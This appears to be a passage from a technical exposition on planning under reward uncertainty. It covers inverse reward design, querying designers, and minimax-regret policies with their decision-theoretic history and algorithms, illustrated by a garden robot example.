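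The inference can also produce a confident but wrong answer if the designer's objective is not among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that receives terrain as colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue comes close to what the designer wants. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a related experiment he ran with Smitha Milli, in which a robot inferred its user's preferences from orders. Irrelevant features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out. When relevant features were missing, the robot sometimes disobeyed from the first round and never really recovered.

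### Combining evidence from several environments

A designer with several training environments can write a separate proxy for each. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) multiply the likelihoods of these proxies to get one posterior. Suppose the owner's proxy for the original garden sends the robot round the flower bed, which suggests a true penalty above 1.71. In a second garden, where the detour takes two steps longer, her proxy sends the robot across the bed, which suggests a penalty below about 3.1. Together the proxies suggest a penalty between 1.71 and about 3.1, even if neither is right about the other garden.

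Ratner and colleagues asked 30 people to set rewards with sliders in five grid worlds, and another 60 to do so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Part of the benefit could have come from the inference alone, so the researchers also applied it to the single rewards. This helped, but the separate rewards still did better.

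The advantage of separate design depended on how well the problem could be divided. It was clearest when each grid world contained three or four of the five terrains, and the two methods did about equally well when each contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, separate design no longer saved a significant amount of time, although regret was still lower. When few reward functions produced the right behaviour in an environment, designing a reward for it took longer, but regret in new environments was lower afterwards, presumably because a successful proxy then gives more information about the objective.

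The participants saw the correct trajectory and had to reproduce it, whereas a real designer has to decide what she wants. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the posterior mean, so their results suggest that the inference finds better rewards but don't show that it makes a robot cautious.

Multiplying likelihoods can go badly wrong if the assumptions behind them are false. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Her words are taken as near-certain evidence that she prefers toast, and her choices as near-certain evidence that she prefers cake. Every candidate reward function is then very unlikely under one of the two likelihoods, so their product may be meaningless. The paper proposes falling back on a wider range of reward functions, which covers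 behaviour between the two extremes. The robot then keeps both options available or asks Alice. But a wider range gives the robot less guidance about what to do now.

### Asking the designer

A finished proxy mostly shows what the designer thinks is best in the training environment and reveals little about how she would rank the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them, because the program never wrongly chose one in testing. Asking her to choose between a reward that would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight reveals her dislike of overnight flights, although she wants neither ticket.

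Their method asks a series of such questions, each offering a small set of reward functions, and updates the posterior after every answer. It picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers, and well-chosen ones did better still. In another version, Alice sets the weights of a few features while the rest stay fixed. The answers came from simulated designers who behaved exactly as the inference assumed, so the simulations don't show how well people would answer.

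Questions about the training environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never appears there, which is the problem Lavaland was designed to illustrate. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the system propose new environments. It looks for one where it would learn the most about the objective from a new proxy, shows that environment to the designer and asks her to revise the reward.

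They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, the proposed environments reduced regret faster than random environments or the most crowded ones. The current reward caused a crash in some proposed environments that looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards with each method. On average, the proposed environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the track. He and Dragan note that the system needs a large collection of possible environments that includes what the car will encounter in use. For example, if no simulated road has lava on it, the system can't alert the designer to lava before the car reaches it.

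Liampas collects environments while the agent is in use and asks the designer about them in batches. In one simulation, every new batch contained features absent from earlier ones. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with 30 or fewer when all the features were present from the start. Each question needs a separate answer for every environment in the batch, so the owner has to give ten answers to a single question about ten gardens. Until she does, the robot has to plan cautiously around anything new.

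## How minimax regret chooses a policy, and how it differs from expected value and maximin

Unlike maximin, minimax regret doesn't need a separately chosen reference point. It compares a policy's value under each reward function with the best value any policy could achieve under that function, so adding the same constant to both values doesn't change the regret.

### Regret in three steps

Regan and Boutilier define the criterion with three formulas, in which 𝓕 is the set of visitation frequencies possible in the environment and ℛ is the feasible reward set. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a list **f** from 𝓕.

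The first formula gives the regret of **f** if **r** is the designer's objective, with **g** as the best policy under **r**:

$$R(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{r}) = \max_{\mathbf{g}\in\mathcal{F}}\; \mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{f})$$

The second gives the policy's largest regret over all feasible reward functions:

$$MR(\mathbf{f},\mathcal{R}) = \max_{\mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}}\; R(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{r})$$

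The third finds the policy for which this largest regret is smallest:

$$MMR(\mathcal{R}) = \min_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}}\; MR(\mathbf{f},\mathcal{R})$$

If the resulting number is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any feasible reward function.

In the dry garden, crossing the bed is worth 8.1 − 0.9w and taking the path is worth 6.561, where the flower penalty w is between 0 and 4. The regret from taking the path is largest when w is 0, because crossing would have earned 1.539 more, while the regret from crossing is largest when w is 4, because the path would have earned 2.061 more. The path therefore has the smaller maximum regret of the two routes.

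Regan and Boutilier also describe the choice as a game. The designer picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function that makes her regret as large as possible, along with the best policy under that reward function. If the robot takes the path, the adversary sets w to 0 and chooses the route across the bed. This adversary can cause regret only by choosing a policy that would have done better, whereas the adversary in maximin only has to find a reward function under which the designer's policy has a low value, even if every other policy would have done worse.

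In the garden, the three rules happen to agree. Maximin also selects the path, because its lowest value is 6.561, compared with 4.5 for crossing. Expected value selects the path too if all penalties between 0 and 4 are equally likely, because the average penalty of 2 makes crossing worth 6.3.

### Three rules, three choices

The rules lead to different choices in a slightly more complex example. A designer has three policies, P, Q and S, and two feasible reward functions, r₁ and r₂. She thinks r₁ is right with probability 0.8.

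| Policy | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Expected value | Lowest value | Regret under r₁ | Regret under r₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | **8** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | **3** |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Expected value picks P, maximin picks S, and minimax regret picks Q. Policy Q performs close to the best policy under each reward function, although it is not the best under either.

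Maximin and minimax regret rate S differently because of r₁, under which S earns 5 and P earns 10. Maximin doesn't penalize S for this gap, since 5 is no lower than what S earns under r₂. Minimax regret counts the gap as a regret of 5, the same as the regret from choosing P when r₂ is the true reward.

### Planning for the mean reward

If pᵢ is the probability that rᵢ is the designer's objective, a policy's expected value is

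$$\sum_i p_i\,(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{f}) = \Big(\sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{r}_i\Big)\cdot\mathbf{f} = \bar{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

Maximising expected value therefore means planning once for the mean reward function **r̄**. A designer who is certain that the flower penalty is 2 and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 4 should install the same policy.

The derivation works only if every term of the sum has the same list **f**. If the environment is uncertain, each environment has its own list, and averaging the environments can give the wrong answer. Suppose the flower penalty is 1 and the garden is equally likely to be dry or wet. Crossing is worth 7.2 in the dry garden and 5.73 in the wet one, an average of 6.46. The path is worth 6.56, so it is the better choice. But in an "average garden", where a quarter of the attempts to leave the flower bed fail, crossing is worth 6.68,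 so a robot that planned for this garden would cross.

The equivalence also fails if the robot can learn more about the reward before it commits to a policy. In the table, a robot that found out which reward function was right could follow P under r₁ and S under r₂, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Planning for the mean reward gives 8 and doesn't account for the value of finding out.

The difference of 1 is also the expected regret of P. For every policy, expected regret is 9 minus expected value, or 1 for P, 2.6 for Q and 4 for S. Halpern and Leung (2018) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that ranking options by expected regret always gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. Minimax regret differs from expected value only because it minimizes the largest regret instead of the average.

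### Randomising, and the least favourable prior

The set 𝓕 includes policies that randomise, and one of these does better than Q. Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin at the start, then follows P with probability p and Q otherwise. Its expected regret is 3(1 − p) under r₁ and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p under r₂. The two are equal at p = 2/7, where both are 15/7, or about 2.14. For Q alone the largest regret is 3. (The robot could also randomise step by step. The average of two lists in 𝓕 is itself in 𝓕, so some single policy has exactly those frequencies.)

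To see that no other mixture does better, suppose that r₁ has probability 4/7. The expected regrets are then

- P: (4/7 × 0) + (3/7 × 5) = 15/7
- Q: (4/7 × 3) + (3/7 × 1) = 15/7
- S: (4/7 × 5) + (3/7 × 0) = 20/7

Under these probabilities, every policy or mixture has an expected regret of at least 15/7. The largest regret can't be smaller than the expected regret, so it is also at least 15/7. The mixture of P and Q has a largest regret of exactly 15/7.

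Statisticians call the prior that gives r₁ a probability of 4/7 the *least favourable prior*, because it maximises the expected regret of the best available policy. If r₁ were more likely, P would have a lower expected regret, and if it were less likely, Q would. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two numbers match for any finite set of policies and reward functions. Leonard Savage (1972) adds in *The Foundations of Statistics* that the minimax policy has the same regret under every reward function that has positive probability under some least favourable prior. This is why setting the two regrets equal gave the right answer.

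The calculation produces the prior, which need not resemble the designer's beliefs. Savage complains that the analogy with games has led people to think the rule assumes that nature is malevolent. In the table, the least favourable prior for regret puts more weight on r₁, the reward function under which P and Q have their higher values. For maximin, any prior that gives r₁ a probability of at most 1/3 is least favourable.

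The regret of 15/7 is an average over the coin toss. If the coin selects P and r₂ is right, the robot's regret is 5. A firm with a thousand robots, each tossing its own coin, would have an average regret close to 15/7. The owner of a single robot may reasonably prefer Q, which never has a regret above 3. Someone who maximises expected value gains nothing from the coin, since a weighted average of several expected values cannot exceed the highest of them.

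### Shifting and rescaling a reward function

Small changes to the table show what each rule depends on. The choices below are among policies that don't randomise.

| Change to the table | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | S | Q |
| Add 100 to every value under r₂ | P | P | Q |
| Multiply every value under r₂ by 10 | S | Q | S |
| Add a policy Z, worth 0 under r₁ and 12 under r₂ | P | S | S |

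With a discount factor of 0.9, visitation frequencies add up to 10, so a bonus of 10 on every step under r₂ adds 100 to every policy's value under r₂. The robot gets this bonus whatever it does, so the bonus is no reason to prefer one policy to another. Expected value and minimax regret still choose the same policies as before. Maximin switches from S to P because all three policies now have their lowest value under r₁, so r₂ no longer affects its choice.

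Puppe and Schlag (2006) say a central objection to maximin is that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. They show that the axioms usually given for maximin support it only if the payoffs in different states overlap. When payoffs in some states are always lower than in the others, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores those states. After the shift, r₁ is such a state, since no policy earns more than 10 under r₁ or less than 100 under r₂.

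Rescaling is a problem for all three rules. Multiplying r₂ by 10 raises the expected values of Q and S to 13.6 and 14, while P stays at 8. The largest regrets become 50 for P, 10 for Q and 5 for S. The designer can't tell r₂ from its rescaled version by watching someone who behaves optimally, because both rank all policies in the same order. Boutilier (2003) found that decisions based on averaging over possible utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented.

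The choice of units can change the robot's policy even in the garden. Suppose a step on the flowers is either half as bad as a step on the vegetables is good, or four times as bad. If the designer fixes the value of the vegetables at 1, the flower penalty is 0.5 or 4. The largest regret is 1.089 for the path and 2.061 for crossing, so the robot takes the path. If she fixes the flower penalty at 1 instead, the vegetables are worth 2 or 0.25. This doubles all values in the first case and divides them by four in the second. The largest regret becomes 2.178 for the path and 0.515 for crossing, so the robot crosses. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected-value choice also switches from the path to crossing.

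One utility function provides a common scale when the unknown is a fact about the world, such as the weather, but a designer who is unsure of the reward function has to choose the scale and justify it. If she sells her vegetables at a known price and is unsure only about the flowers, she has a good reason to keep the value of the vegetables fixed. Savage points out that money, lives or hospital bed days are sometimes so nearly proportional to utility that they can be used in its place.

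She could instead rescale each reward function so that the best available policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. But this treats the reward functions as equally important without evidence that they are, and it makes the scale depend on which policies are available. If r₁ had a probability of 0.55, adding Z to the rescaled table would change even the expected-value choice from Q to P.

### From Wald's rule to Savage's

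Minimax regret began as an attempt to repair maximin. Abraham Wald had built a theory of statistical decisions around minimising the largest "negative income", which amounts to maximin. In 1951 Savage proposed minimising the largest *loss* instead, meaning the shortfall from the best income possible in that state of the world. He avoided the word "regret" because he found it emotionally charged and because it suggests that people always find out what they missed. He claimed little originality because he had thought this was what Wald meant until Wald told him otherwise. Halpern and Leung also credit the economist Jürg Niehans with the rule.

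Savage argues against maximin with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit either way. Using it leads to an injury worth −10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 99% of the time. Someone who follows the test can expect −1.09 if the ladder is defective, slightly worse than the −1 from throwing it away, so a maximin decision-maker throws the ladder away whatever the test shows. But always throwing it away has a regret of 2 if the ladder is sound, while following the test has an expected regret of at most 0.09, so a minimax-regret decision-maker uses the test result.

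But Savage did not endorse minimax regret as a general rule. In the early 1950s, he imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, he would toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept, but he expected his readers to see that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment.

Savage thought the rule acceptable when the minimax loss is small compared with what other serious options could lose. If a friend recommends a different option on a tip from his broker, one can reply that the minimax option's loss has a known, tolerable limit, which the friend's option could exceed. Savage thought such situations were common because people can often gather evidence cheaply. In one example, Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a measure, Paul is certain that 55% opposed it, and they must bet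 jointly on the outcome. With no evidence, the minimax loss is 0.5. Without either changing his mind, they can reduce it to about 0.0008 by agreeing to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots.

This defence gives little support to choosing Q in the table, because Q's largest regret, 3, is not small compared with 5. In the preface to the 1972 second edition of his book, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had once hoped to justify.

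Stoye's *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity* (2012) reviews work that applies minimax methods to estimation and treatment choice. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues proposed minimax regret for cases where the unknown is a user's utility function instead of the state of the world. Regan and Boutilier built on that work.

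### An unchosen option can change the choice

Adding policy Z, worth 0 under r₁ and 12 under r₂, raises the best value under r₂ from 5 to 12. The largest regrets become 12 for P, 8 for Q, 7 for S and 10 for Z. The minimax-regret choice changes from Q to S, even though the values of Q and S haven't changed.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that no sensible notion of the "best" option could behave like this. Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who switches from chicken to duck because he hears that the butcher also has geese.

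Randomising does not remove the problem. With Z available, the best mixture is Q with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3, so the robot stops using P even though P is no worse than before. Savage shows that adding an option can lead to a solution that uses neither the new option nor any option from the original solution.

Gulko and Leung (2015) explain in *Maximin Safety* that a new option can change the order of the others only if it is strictly the best in some state. For example, adding a policy worth 6 under r₁ and 4.8 under r₂ would not change any of the regrets in the table. People's choices can shift even when the new option is never the best. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of participants chose a good pen over $6 in cash. In another group, which was also offered an ugly pen that almost nobody wanted, 46% chose the good pen. Minimax regret can't produce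 this shift, because the ugly pen is never the best option.

A robot's options are everything it is able to do. Opening a gate or fitting a new tool enlarges 𝓕 and may change which of the old policies has the smallest maximum regret. Two robots with the same feasible reward set could therefore behave differently because one has an ability it never uses.

Savage replied that nobody he knew of claimed minimax regret finds the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where a person can't say what "best" means. A consistent ranking of options, together with some other reasonable conditions, would practically amount to having probabilities, which the person lacks. He also found it natural for a group whose members disagree to switch from one existing option to another when a new one appears. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck after hearing that goose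 is available.

### Which axiom to give up

Every rule behaves oddly in some case, so mathematicians have compared the rules by the axioms they satisfy. Milnor (1951) made an early comparison in *Games Against Nature*. Minimax regret violates his axiom that adding a new option must not change the ranking of the old ones, while maximin violates the axiom that adding a constant to every payoff in one state must not change the ranking.

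Giving every possibility the same probability and maximising expected value satisfies both axioms, but the choice depends on how the designer counts the possibilities. If she gives r₁ and r₂ a probability of one half each, she chooses Q. If she lists r₂ three times in different words and gives each of the four entries a quarter, she chooses S. Repeating an entry doesn't change a maximum or a minimum, so maximin and minimax regret still choose the same policies.

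Jörg Stoye (2011) identifies the axiom that separates minimax regret from maximin as *independence*. In the form that Gulko and Leung give, a preference between two options must survive if a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third option:

$$f \succeq_M g \iff pf + (1-p)h \;\succeq_{pM+(1-p)h}\; pg + (1-p)h$$

The subscripts stand for the menu of available options, which is mixed in the same way. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot follows its own policy or a fixed fallback worth 0 under r₁ and 10 under r₂. The values become 5 and 5 for P, 3.5 and 7 for Q, and 2.5 and 7.5 for S. Maximin ranked S above Q before the mixing, but now it ranks Q above S, and P above both. The mixing halves every regret, so minimax regret still selects Q.

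The fallback is the same whichever policy the designer installs, so it probably shouldn't affect her choice. This seems a good reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin. A drawback of minimax regret is that its ranking of two policies can depend on which other policies are available.

Maximin and minimax regret share two other axioms in Gulko and Leung's list. Under *symmetry*, no event counts as more likely than another, even if one covers a single reward function and the other covers twenty. Under *ambiguity aversion*, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the table, P and S both have a largest regret of 5, but choosing between them with a fair coin reduces it to 2.5.

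Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, also interprets menu dependence, treating a person's sensitivity to irrelevant options as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the person can't express as a single set of probabilities. On this view, a designer's choices depend on the menu because she lacks a definite prior. This helps explain menu dependence, but she still has to decide carefully which options to include when she calculates regret.

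### Ignoring what the designer believes

Bayesians object most to this symmetry. Minimax regret without randomising selects Q whether the designer gives r₁ a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. By expected value, Q is the best choice only if that probability is between 1/3 and 4/7. Above 4/7, P is best, and below 1/3, S is best. At 0.99, P has an expected value of 9.9 and Q has 6.97.

Savage illustrates the objection with an example from Herman Rubin. The task is to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The obvious estimate is the share of heads observed, and the minimax estimate moves that share slightly towards one half. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate's largest expected penalty is about 0.6% lower than that of the observed share. But its expected penalty is lower only if the true frequency is within about 0.04 of one half. At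 a frequency of 0.6, its expected penalty is 3.5% higher. If the coin always lands heads, the observed share is exactly right, while the minimax estimate is not. Few people would want the minimax estimate, because few are confident enough that a coin is almost fair.

The usual reply is that people often have no definite prior to ignore. Halpern and Leung describe a robot that has fallen down the stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes, breaking either one or ten of them depending on the height of the stairs. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back is worth 0 in both cases, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999, respectively. With equal probabilities, checking has the highest expected value. If the probability of ten broken cupcakes is 0.51, going back is best, and if it is 0.49, continuing is best. A robot that doesn't know how high the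 stairs are has no grounds for choosing among these probabilities. Minimax regret selects checking, whose largest regret is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for the other two options.

Savage makes a similar concession, although he was a leading advocate of personal probabilities. He grants that a person's probability judgements can be so vague that they don't trust a calculation based on them, but they can still be sure of the limit on their loss.

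A designer may know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. She can then use *minimax expected regret*, which means calculating each policy's expected regret under every prior she considers reasonable and picking the policy whose highest result is lowest. If she puts the probability of r₁ between 0.7 and 0.9, the highest expected regret is 1.5 for P, 2.8 for Q and 4.5 for S, so she picks P. The rule is the same as minimax regret, and selects Q, if she allows every probability from 0 to 1, and it is the same as expected value if she allows only one. The objection that minimax regret ignores beliefs is therefore strongest when a designer has beliefs about the probabilities but doesn't use them.

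The result can depend heavily on which priors count as reasonable. Halpern and Leung propose giving each prior a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying its expected regret by that weight. A prior loses weight if the evidence was less likely under it than under other priors. When the evidence comes from a stable source, the weights gradually concentrate on the prior closest to the truth, and the rule's choices approach those of expected value. If the designer's objective is unknown, that evidence has to come from the designer.

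## Computing minimax-regret policies and asking questions that reduce the regret

With two reward functions and three policies, a designer can find the minimax-regret choice by hand. If she can give only a lower and an upper bound for each reward, infinitely many reward functions are possible, and she needs an algorithm. She also has to decide which bounds to tighten, because tightening each one takes time and thought. In a 2009 paper, Regan and Boutilier addressed the two problems together, using the policy their algorithm finds to choose the next question to ask the designer.

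### Why planning one step at a time fails

Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. It can also find a maximin policy when each reward has its own bounds. The worst case is then the lower bound at every step, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the rewards again each time.

Regret requires the adversary to compare two policies under the same reward function. Suppose the flower penalty is between 0 and 4, and the robot crosses the bed at once. If the penalty stays fixed, the robot's regret is at most 2.061, at a penalty of 4. If the adversary can reset the penalty at every step, it can set the penalty to 4 at step one, while the robot is on the bed, and to 0 after that. A policy that waits one step in the shed and then crosses would earn 7.29, compared with the robot's 4.5. The regret is then 2.79,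 which no fixed penalty could produce.

Regan and Boutilier rejected step-by-step planning because it gives the adversary too much power by letting it choose a different reward function at each step. Their algorithm makes the adversary choose one reward function for the robot's whole lifetime.

### Taking turns with the adversary

In terms of visitation frequencies, the minimax-regret policy is the solution of a linear program:

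$$\min_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F},\,\delta}\ \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}\le\delta \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{g}\in\mathcal{F},\ \mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}$$

Each constraint says that the value of one alternative policy **g** can exceed that of **f** by at most δ under one reward function **r**. There are infinitely many constraints, but those at the corners of the feasible reward set imply the rest, because the difference in value is linear in **r**. Even so, a process with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards, and if each has its own bounds, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

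Regan and Boutilier therefore use *constraint generation*, which starts with few or no constraints and adds others as needed. Each round first solves the *master problem*, which is the linear program above with only the constraints found so far. This gives the best policy against an adversary who may use only those pairs of reward function and rival. The round then solves the *subproblem*, which finds the pair, among all possible pairs, that causes this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than the master problem's δ, the algorithm adds the pair as a constraint and starts another round. If the two are equal, the policy also satisfies all the missing constraints, and the algorithm stops.

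In the dry garden, with a flower penalty between 0 and 4, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Master's policy | Master's δ | Worst penalty and rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the path (arbitrary start) | 0 | 0, crossing | 1.539 |
| 2 | Cross the bed | 0 | 4, taking the path | 2.061 |
| 3 | Cross with probability 0.43 | 0.881 | Either of the above | 0.881 |

The designer can stop before the two numbers meet and still know her current policy's largest possible regret and the most another policy could reduce it. The master's δ is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because its adversary has fewer options, and the subproblem's answer is an upper bound, because it is the largest regret of an actual policy. On 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

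The subproblem takes almost all of the computing time. Its objective, **r**·**g** − **r**·**f**, multiplies two unknowns, the reward function and the rival's frequencies, which a linear program cannot do. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by describing the rival through its values instead:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mathbf{r},V,Q,I}\quad & \sum_s \alpha(s)V(s)-\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\\
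& Q(s,a)\le V(s)\le Q(s,a)+M\,(1-I(s,a))\\
& \sum_a I(s,a)=1,\quad I(s,a)\in\{0,1\},\quad \mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}
\end{aligned}$$

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and I(s, a) is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s. For that action, the second line of constraints forces V(s) to equal Q(s, a). For the other actions, the large number M keeps the upper limit on V(s) from binding. V is therefore the value of the best policy under **r**, and the first sum is the rival's expected value.

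This is a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. It has one yes-or-no variable for every state and action. The time needed to solve it grew so fast with the number of states that exact answers were feasible only for small problems.

The faster alternative is to let each I(s, a) be a fraction, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. The rival can then split its choice evenly between two actions, and V(s) can exceed the value of both by as much as M/2, so V is no longer reliable. But the resulting reward function is still feasible, so Regan and Boutilier compute the best policy for it and use that policy as the rival. Over 100 runs, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, and errors did not grow with the number of states.

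The approximate adversary may fail to find the worst reward function, so it can underestimate the regret but never overestimate it. A designer who wants a guarantee can solve the exact subproblem once, for the final policy.

### Policies that could be best

Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. They also proposed algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions.

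The difficulty lies in the adversary's problem. The best achievable value is the maximum of many linear functions of **r**, so a policy's regret is greatest at a corner of the feasible set, and there may be no quick way to find that corner. For maximin, the adversary minimises only one linear function, so Regan and Boutilier needed just two linear programs.

Later algorithms use the fact that few policies can serve as the adversary's rival. A policy is *nondominated* if it is optimal under at least one feasible reward function. The rival is always nondominated, since the adversary picks the best policy for its chosen reward function. In the garden, only two routes from the shed are nondominated. Crossing the bed is optimal if the penalty is below 1.71, and taking the path is optimal if it is above.

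Xu and Mannor used these policies to write the whole problem as one large linear program. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, kept the rounds of constraint generation but replaced the mixed-integer subproblem with one small linear program for each nondominated policy **g**:

$$\max_{\mathbf{r}\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

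The policy with the largest answer is the rival. On random problems with three to seven states, this method took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. Xu and Mannor's program took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 nondominated policies.

These times assume that the designer already has the list of nondominated policies. To build it, Regan and Boutilier start with one such policy and consider small changes to it, in which the agent takes a different action once and then follows the original policy. For each change, they use a linear program to search for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy would do better than every policy on the list. If there is one, they find the optimal policy for that reward function and add it to the list. The list is complete when no change to any listed policy passes this test.

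The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers the reward function contains. With a reward that depended on only two features of the state, the average list grew from 3.5 policies in worlds with four states to 11.3 in worlds with 64. In worlds with 64 states, adding unknown numbers to the reward had a far larger effect:

| Unknown numbers in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
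|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A designer who can describe her objective with a few weights can therefore work with a fairly large world. But if every state and action has its own unknown reward, even a tiny world can have a huge number of nondominated policies.

She can also stop building the list before it is complete. If the best listed policy is at most ε worse than the best policy overall under every feasible reward function, the list understates every regret by at most ε, so she can add ε to the computed regret to get a valid guarantee. In worlds with 256 states and six unknown numbers, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours on average, and each regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds. The designer doesn't have to wait long between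 questions because the policies are found only once, before the first question.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found that building the list takes most of the total time and developed a faster method. They treat the feasible reward set as divided into regions, with one nondominated policy optimal in each. In the garden, the set is a line from 0 to 4, with two regions that meet at 1.71.

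Their algorithm starts at any point on the map and finds the optimal policy there. It works out the borders of that policy's region from the condition that no single change of action would improve the policy. For each border, it uses a linear program to find a reward function just on the other side, then solves the process for that function to identify the neighbouring policy. It continues until it has visited every region.

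None of these steps takes longer as the list grows, so the total time is proportional to the number of policies. In the earlier method, each linear program compares a candidate with every policy found so far. On larger problems, Oh and Kim's algorithm was typically faster by several orders of magnitude. But the number of regions can be as large as the number of ways to assign an action to every state.

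An approximate version draws random straight lines across the map and collects the policies whose regions they cross. In worlds with 64 states and four unknown numbers, it brought the error in minimax regret below 1% in 33 seconds on average. The earlier method did not get that close within 20 minutes, but it needed fewer policies. To bring the error below 10%, the earlier method needed 56 policies on average, while the approximate version collected 575 because its random lines are not aimed at the policies that matter most.

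### When the environment is uncertain as well

All these methods assume that each policy has a single list of visitation frequencies, so they don't work if the transition probabilities are also uncertain. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) handled this by sampling a finite number of models, each with its own transitions and rewards.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, returned to dynamic programming by splitting a policy's regret into losses at individual decisions. They work with costs and a goal state, but their equation has the same form for discounted rewards:

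$$\text{reg}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\text{gap}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{reg}(s')\Big]$$

$$\text{gap}(s,a)=V^{*}(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')$$

V\* is the best achievable value, so the gap is what the agent loses by taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards. In the dry garden with a flower penalty of 1, a robot that takes the path loses 7.2 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 0.639 on its first move and nothing after that. This equals its total regret, 7.2 − 6.561. The equation holds exactly for any policy in a single known model.

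Rigter and colleagues find a policy for many possible models by letting an adversary pick the worst model at each step while the agent picks the action that limits the regret. They state that this gives an exact solution to the minimax-regret problem if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that learning about one state-action pair gives no information about any other.

A small example shows that independence is not enough. A robot can harvest a bed worth 0 or 10, or walk on. If it walks on, it can either harvest a second bed, also worth 0 or 10, or take a guaranteed 4. Rewards are not discounted. Taking the 4 has a maximum regret of 6, because the best alternative is worth at most 10. Harvesting either bed has a maximum regret of 10, because that bed may be worth 0 and the other may be worth 10.

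The step-by-step adversary, however, counts the loss from the certain 4 twice. At the first decision it sets the first bed's value to 10 and the second's to 0, so walking on loses 10 − 4 = 6. At the second decision it sets the second bed's value to 10, so taking the 4 loses another 6. The total is 12, and the algorithm chooses one of the beds instead. The two beds are independent, but the loss at the first decision depends on the second bed's value, which the adversary can change between decisions. This is the same problem as with the flower penalty that changes at every step.

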